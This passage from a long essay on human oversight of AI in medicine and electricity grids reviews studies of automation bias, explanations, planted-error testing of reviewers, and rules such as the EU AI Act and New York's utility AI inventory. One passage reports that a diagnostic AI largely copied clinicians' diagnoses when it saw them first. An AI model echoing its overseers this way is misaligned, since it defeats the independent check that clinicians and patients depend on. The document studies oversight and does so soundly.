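The AI alone would be wrong in 5 per cent of cases, so the second reviewer slightly raises the error rate. Even the first reviewer adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly changes more than 4.2 per cent of correct outputs. If the AI errs in only 1 per cent of cases, that limit drops to 0.8 per cent. However, the formula gives all mistakes equal weight, and a hospital may reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed cancer.

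A good remedy therefore has to help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. Both *c* and *w* rise if reviewers simply become more suspicious of everything, and fall if they become more trusting.

### Rudin and London on opaque models

One proposal is to use only models that people can interpret from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin (2018) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and objects to the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. The second model can't match the original perfectly, or nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, don't show what the network did with those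 parts. In one of Rudin's examples, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. She draws on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical network from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by 1 per cent at most. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

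The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine is a poor place to insist on explanations, because doctors often lack them too. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed it was false. London thinks a blanket preference for simpler models leads to avoidable deaths. He would rather have regulators limit each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, and test it against ordinary care in trials that measure patients' outcomes.

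Both sides can cite the same well-known example. A neural network trained on pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the rest. This was true in the training data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The developers chose a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needs that care. That is correct, but someone first has to notice the difference, and a readable model makes that easier.

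The hospital and grid cases support both London and Rudin in part. Epic's first sepsis model was a weighted sum, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before an independent test showed how poorly it performed. Its successor is harder to follow but predicts better. This favours London's emphasis on testing, although anyone who read the first model's inputs could have questioned why they included antibiotic orders. The Swedish breast-screening trial provided the kind of evidence London wants for a neural network, and Rudin accepts that such networks have a large advantage with images. On simulated grids, a controller with no learned decision rule barely improved when its designers added learned parts, as Rudin might have predicted.

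The two positions conflict only when the interpretable model is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability even then, partly because clinicians may prefer it and an accurate tool has no benefit if they ignore it. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction makes sense if the clinician making the final decision is a real check, which depends on how often she catches the system's errors.

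### Explanations that reviewers don't use

Rudin's doubts about added explanations have held up fairly well in experiments with clinicians. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and large experiment, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased model. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

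| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline accuracy) | 73.0% | |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little, but they left most of the harm in place. Yet the problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the clinicians had some epistemic access to the fault but didn't recognise it as one.

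Later findings are mostly similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when the researchers added heat maps, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured how much people liked or trusted an explanation, which is weak evidence of whether they would catch an error.

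Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them spot the AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations improved their decisions by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improves accuracy as long as the AI is better than its users. If the AI deteriorates, the same explanations will lead users to accept more of its errors.

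There are exceptions. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports tasks in which both the person and the AI were wrong at first, and seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction led people to the right answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants that may explain the mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A grid operator can check a proposed switching plan with a quick power-flow calculation, but a doctor looking at a heat map on a chest X-ray still has to read the X-ray.

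Checking an AI's citations gives physicians useful information, but it can also mislead them. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 92.9 per cent of questions when most of the physicians who checked its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent when they did not. But physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when a wrong one seemed well supported.

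*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, some written by a language model, increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an explanation tested on specialists will be safe for trainees or patients.

Explanations have a better record as a tool for developers, who have time to investigate. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. An engineer who finds this before launch can remove the variable, but a nurse who sees it on a screen during a shift has no clear way to act on it.

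### Showing doubt, or several options

Reviewers could direct their attention better if they knew which outputs were doubtful. The 72-physician trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a version of this idea by showing physicians the language model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help only if it shows lower confidence when the model is wrong, and showing green for a wrong diagnosis would make matters worse.

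People may also ignore signs of doubt. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate assessments behind the AI's price, one from the car's photos and one from its specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen cases in which agreement was unrelated to accuracy. When the assessments conflicted, participants behaved as if they hadn't seen the disagreement. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability.

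Offering several options is another way to leave the decision open, and TenneT's GridOptions tool does this. The best test of this approach in medicine produced evidence against it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases that required choosing fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. A panel of five experts had graded every possible choice beforehand. The AI had done well on average in past records but was weak on complex cases like these.

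| Advice shown | Best choices by physicians | Best choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from having no AI. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a slightly different treatment, such as a little more fluid or a lower drug dose, and these adjusted plans were usually better. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Those who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or bad, and some were frustrated by opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

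A choice of options therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgement, though this isn't a reason to reject GridOptions, whose users have hours to compare strategies.

### Answering before the AI does

A simple way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to make her record it before she sees the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other versions delay the AI's answer or ask the reviewer to say why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* concludes that, for one-off decisions, such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

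Forcing designs don't always work. In a study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing designs made automation bias worse. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. Recording the first answer shows an auditor what the person thought, but it doesn't help that person decide whether to keep the answer.

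The order in which the clinician and the AI give their opinions can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a system that compared the clinician's opinion with the AI's and summarised where they differed. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, compared with 75 per cent for conventional resources, so having the clinician answer first brought no obvious advantage. One reason may be that the AI copied the clinician's answers. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, and 3 per cent when the AI did. The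 developers had instructed the AI to reason independently, but hiding the clinician's answer from it until it has finished would be safer.

Forcing designs are also unpopular and slow. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier findings that people often found the designs that reduced over-reliance most frustrating or cumbersome to use. A radiologist who must read every mammogram before seeing the AI's score saves no time on that reading. A hospital that bought the software to save time will be tempted to turn the safeguard off, so it makes sense to reserve forcing designs for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse.

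### Reviewing fewer cases

A hospital can instead send people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 35 of the errors. A reviewer who sees only those 200 and catches 80 per cent of the errors corrects 28, leaving 22. If she also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct outputs she sees, she adds about three errors. The final error rate is 2.5 per cent, slightly lower than the 2.9 per cent when a reviewer with the same error rates checks all 1,000 cases.

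The weak point is that nobody will review the 15 errors about which the AI was confident. If drift makes the AI confidently wrong more often, the review queue won't get longer. To detect this, a hospital would also have to send a reviewer a random sample of the confident cases.

The reviewer must also be better than the AI on the cases she receives. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested an AI that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. The AI was right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for physicians. At those rates, referring cases to physicians at random would lower accuracy. Referral improves accuracy only if physicians do better than the AI on the images that are difficult for the AI.

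The Swedish breast screening trial is the strongest real-world support for this approach. But a radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely skip the low-risk ones.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A hospital can't learn from any of these remedies what share of errors its reviewers catch, since nobody has a list of the errors they missed. Airports have long measured this for security screeners with software that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was artificial. Managers learn how often each screener spots the threats, and screeners get regular practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

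*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors, called canaries, in AI output. If a reviewer misses one, that could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

A small test can detect a serious decline in how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a hospital plants ten errors and investigates if a reviewer catches five or fewer. A reviewer whose true catch rate has fallen to 30 per cent would trigger an investigation 95 per cent of the time, and one who still catches 80 per cent would do so only 3 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent would take far more planted errors.

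The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the trial of AI-drafted discharge documents, clinicians caught most unsupported additions but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that planted only invented symptoms would conclude that its doctors were reading carefully, even if they were missing most of the abbreviation errors. The test also needs outputs known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

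Planting errors in live medical records is riskier than planting them in an X-ray of a suitcase. If the software fails to remove a false allergy or dose after the test, the error could harm the patient. The hospital could keep each test document out of the patient's record until the reviewer has responded, or use copies of old cases. Old cases are safer, but staff may recognise them as a test and read them more carefully than usual.

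Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get quicker while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. A measure can also lose its meaning once people have a target to meet. For example, if the hospital expects every review to last a minute, reviewers can leave the page open for a minute without reading it.

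### Practice without the AI

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks. In the sepsis experiment, the researchers withheld the AI's advice in one randomly chosen case per physician, which is a useful way to combine practice with measurement. A radiology department could withhold the advice for a small share of scans, then show the AI's result before anyone reports to the patient, so that nobody loses the benefit of the software.

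Grid operators can't practise on a real emergency, so they need simulators, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. A useful session would include failures of the tools as well as failures of the grid. The instructor could freeze the alarms without warning, or feed the advice tool an outdated network model so that its suggestions look consistent but are wrong. She could then record how long the operators take to notice and whether they can relieve an overloaded line without the tool. It is unclear how often operators need such sessions. Studies of colonoscopy, the best evidence on lost skills in medicine, conflict on whether skills are lost.

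### Remedies without a field trial

Recent frameworks for human oversight contain plenty of advice but little evidence from real operation. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar in Germany that treated oversight as something to measure and improve repeatedly. Participants proposed comparing an AI's performance with and without oversight, and recording how often people detect wrong outputs and how long they take to resolve a problem. Plans for later work included a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

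*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* draws twelve recommendations from workshops in which people checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear role, some insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and a chance to contribute something of their own. These wishes are sensible, but the workshops didn't measure whether an interface that met them would help people catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues offer the longest list of remedies, including breaks, shifts and rewards for careful review, but their position paper doesn't test any of them.

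A hospital could run the missing trial itself by randomly assigning reviewers to the ordinary interface or to one where they enter their own answer first, then planting the same errors in both. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 70 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent power, would take about 93 planted errors in each group. With ten reviewers per group and two planted errors per reviewer each week, the trial would last about five weeks, or somewhat longer because some reviewers are consistently better than others. The hospital should also count how many correct outputs each group overrules and measure how long the reviews take, since staff will probably abandon a safeguard that doubles their workload.

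## What laws and regulators require

Hospitals and utilities could test their human checks voluntarily, but few have published such tests. Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of human oversight of AI in critical systems. They mostly want organisations to describe the software, keep records and assign people to monitor it. Whether these requirements would expose failures like those in the earlier cases depends on details such as how long organisations keep the records and which software counts as AI.

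### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, began auditing how gas, water and electric companies use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission acknowledged in its order that the extent of AI use in the companies' operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports.

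The regulators did know of some uses of AI. Utilities use it to predict outages and electricity demand, and National Grid has a system that helps free up grid capacity for large customers. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. Such analysis might have helped in Ohio in 2003, when three major lines touched overgrown trees.

New York now requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures. Utilities must report every six months and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings were due within 60 days, by about mid-November.

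The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this definition covers much older software. Contingency analysis predicts the effects of a line failure, and an overvoltage relay arguably makes a decision. FirstEnergy's alarm program, which only alerted operators to changes, might not count. A utility that reads the definition broadly will file a very long list. If it counts only learned models, it will leave out the kind of automation involved in both blackouts.

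Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. Its finance chief said that accountability and risk management would stay with people. A regulator can't assess that promise without knowing what the agents do, so even a plain list of the processes would be useful.

An inventory would not have revealed FirstEnergy's frozen alarms, because it would have listed the software whether or not the alarms were working. The New York commission will also compare utilities' procedures with common AI governance frameworks, but a company can have a good written procedure for alarm failures and never rehearse it. The half-yearly reports would be more informative if they included a few measurements for each tool, such as its forecast error, how often staff overruled it, and when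 someone last tested its failure alarm. The commission could then see, for example, that a demand forecast's average error had risen from 2 to 3 per cent since the previous report.

### Advice for industrial control

A utility's list of the AI it uses may be incomplete, because suppliers sometimes add AI features to existing products without the utility knowing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies cover this problem in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the waterworks' dosing pump.

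The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It advises operators to ask suppliers what AI their products contain. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to an AI system instead of giving the AI standing access to that network. At the waterworks, a model could then receive chlorine readings and recommend a dose, but it couldn't control the pump, even if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. It could still recommend the wrong dose.

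The agencies also warn about drift and about operators losing manual skills, and they advise against leaving safety decisions to large language models. Most of this guidance agrees with the engineering evidence, but it is voluntary. Its main effect may come through contracts and audits, if buyers start to demand what it recommends.

### Which systems are high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that a system can enter this class either by being part of a regulated product or by having one of the uses on a separate list.

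The product route covers much of medical AI. It applies when the software is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a tool that scores mammograms would normally qualify. A program that only drafts discharge letters might not count as a medical device, although clinicians can miss many of the errors in such drafts.

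The high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once. Putting a person in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to Cuatrecasas, the system's intended purpose is decisive under the draft guidelines.

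Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component", which lawmakers changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines it as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. An explanatory passage adds that software intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not have a safety function.

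At the waterworks, a model that schedules pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap would probably fall outside the definition, provided its failure couldn't endanger the water supply. But a model that sets the chlorine dose seems to meet the second test, even if its supplier calls it automation, because people would drink water without disinfectant if it failed.

TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify. It relieves congestion, which saves money and keeps lines within their safe loads. A provider could reasonably call this optimisation, but others could argue that a bad switching plan might cause an outage, although the plan would first have to get past an operator and the grid's protective relays. The provider states the intended purpose, so its description of the product partly determines which rules apply. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice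 can settle such a dispute.

A provider can also exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed ending the requirement to register these exempted systems, but Parliament and the member states kept a simplified form of registration, according to the law firm Cooley. Regulators can still use these registrations to look for systems that providers have wrongly exempted.

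### Dates and older systems

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties.

| Type of system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in the listed infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after these dates, the duties will not apply to most systems already on sale unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sells the first unit of an AI scanner in July 2028 can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

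This arrangement suits clinical models badly. Drift doesn't change a model's design, so drift alone would never bring an older product under the Act. Retraining the model to correct the drift might count as a significant change and trigger all the Act's requirements, which gives the manufacturer a reason not to retrain. Medical device law would still require manufacturers to monitor older products after sale, but the Act's specific duties on oversight and logs would not apply.

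The rules for medical AI may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's product list. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to products in that part and have to be introduced through device law. The Digital Omnibus made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

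### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The provider must build suitable oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

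These duties cover a good part of the definition of effective oversight by Sterz and colleagues, which has four conditions.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can disregard, override or stop the system | How quickly an override must work |
| Epistemic access | They can understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output | A source of information independent of the system |
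| Self-control | They can remain aware of automation bias | Time for each case, breaks or workload |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific | Whether targets discourage overrides |

The waterworks operator whose software switched itself back to automatic would have a clear complaint under the first row, stronger than that of the operator whose screen showed readings from the dirty sensor. The Act requires that the second operator be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", as quoted by activemind.legal. But the provider could point out that the display and controls worked as designed and the fault was in the town's sensor.

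The reference to automation bias is unusual in a law. It applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations to people making decisions, as most of the clinical tools in the earlier cases do. But the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and awareness is weak protection, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

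*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also predicts that the awareness duty will be difficult to enforce. For example, a hospital might give each radiologist 15 seconds per image, and they might start accepting whatever the software suggests. The provider could show an inspector a warning about automation bias in the manual, and the hospital could show training certificates and a list of named overseers. Both may have complied on paper without measuring how many errors the radiologists catch.

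In a 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, challenged common assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions. One was that adding a person is enough to make a system safe. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

The vague wording is defensible, since no single time limit would suit both a mammogram and a switching plan, and the Act requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards could supply the detail. A standard for breast screening software, for instance, might require the provider to test readers with a set of known errors and publish the share they caught. Until standards include such requirements, Article 14 mainly ensures that an overseer has controls and instructions.

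The Digital Omnibus weakened a separate duty on training. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. The weaker duty is reasonable for an office using a chatbot to write emails, but less so for a control room, where the only operator on shift may not understand the tool. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

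### Logs and incident reports

The logging duties would help investigators more. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough to investigate the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported after 83 days, but it is too short for breast screening. An interval cancer may appear two years after the mammogram. A clinic that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the log of the AI's score by then. It would also struggle to confirm a slow decline in the AI's accuracy, because doing so can take more than a year of data. Hospitals usually keep patients' records for much longer, but those records may not include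 the score or the software version.

The Act also specifies exactly what a log must contain only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, the provider must decide which events to log. A log of an AI tool's outputs alone would not show whether the clinician accepted them, changed them or never opened them. To find the abbreviation errors that doctors missed in discharge documents, a hospital would need both the tool's original draft and the final version.

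Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, which under the Act include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For infrastructure, the deadline is two days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it doesn't start if neither notices the harm. Engineers fully restored power in Spain within 16 hours, so a company might argue that such a blackout was not irreversible, although any deaths it caused would count. Makers of medical devices report most incidents under device law instead.

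### Planned changes and exempt software in American medicine

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device. This discourages it from updating a model that has drifted, a problem that the European exemption for older systems may make worse. The FDA has tried to solve this by approving predetermined change control plans along with devices, which a change in the law has allowed since December 2022. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without asking again.

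A plan for a sepsis model, for example, might allow the company to retrain it every year on data from recent patients. The plan could require the new version to catch at least 80 per cent of cases in a separate test set, without raising more false alarms than the old one. If the new version failed the test, the old one would stay in use.

Such a plan controls changes that the company chooses to make. It helps against other causes of decline, such as a new laboratory code, only if it also requires the company to monitor the inputs and results. A good plan would also include a way to identify patients whose treatment the model influenced, because their records can distort both the retraining and the test.

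Some software escapes FDA device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with sources such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals rather than to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

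The last condition relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors. Software can meet it by showing its sources, but the study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that reviewing the sources can mislead a physician.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the experiment on sepsis treatment, physicians who saw one recommendation made the best choice at least as often as those who saw several, which gives some reason to doubt a concern critics might raise, that doctors will simply accept a single answer. However, software that offers only one option must first correctly rule out good alternatives.

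The 2022 guidance also listed sepsis-warning software as an example of a device. Bayesian Health announced a clearance in May 2026, which suggests that the FDA still reviews at least some sepsis alerts. The maker of an exempt product needs no authorisation and does not have to report device incidents to the FDA. A hospital may then be the only organisation able to discover that the software is failing, and many hospitals do little monitoring.

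### The cost of compliance

Companies and governments object that such duties can delay useful tools. Cooley reports that industry and member states raised serious concerns about the pace of the AI Act because the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready. The European Union accepted this argument in the Digital Omnibus, which says that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the burden heavier than expected, and that its changes do not reduce the protection of health and safety.

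Delaying useful software can harm patients. In the Swedish breast screening trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If paperwork delayed the same software by a year in a programme that screens 100,000 women annually, about 140 fewer women would have a cancer found at that screening, although the delay wouldn't harm all of them. But the Swedish result is known only because researchers ran a large trial. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without independent evidence, and adopting a poor tool can also harm patients.

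Postponement seems to weaken protection until the duties start, despite the claim that it leaves protection unchanged. For 16 months longer than planned, companies can sell new safety components for European power grids without meeting the Act's requirements on logs or oversight, and they can keep selling those models afterwards if they don't change them. Other laws on product safety, cybersecurity and electricity supply still apply. Some delay was probably justified, because starting on time without standards might have produced a lot of documents without improving safety much. The lack of standards is a weaker reason for permanently exempting unchanged models, because standards will eventually exist.

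Regulators have offered other ways to reduce the burden. Manufacturers can include the Act's checks in the quality systems they already run, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. New York's regulators have started with disclosure, which burdens utilities less than a formal assessment. Rory Christian, who chairs the state's commission, said AI can cut utilities' costs and improve their operations but also brings serious risks. Con Edison said it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers, and National Grid said it would supply the inventory.

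Europe's new timetable is still tight, for example on monitoring AI systems after sale. The original Act told the Commission to issue a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that companies can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must publish both by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for infrastructure begin.
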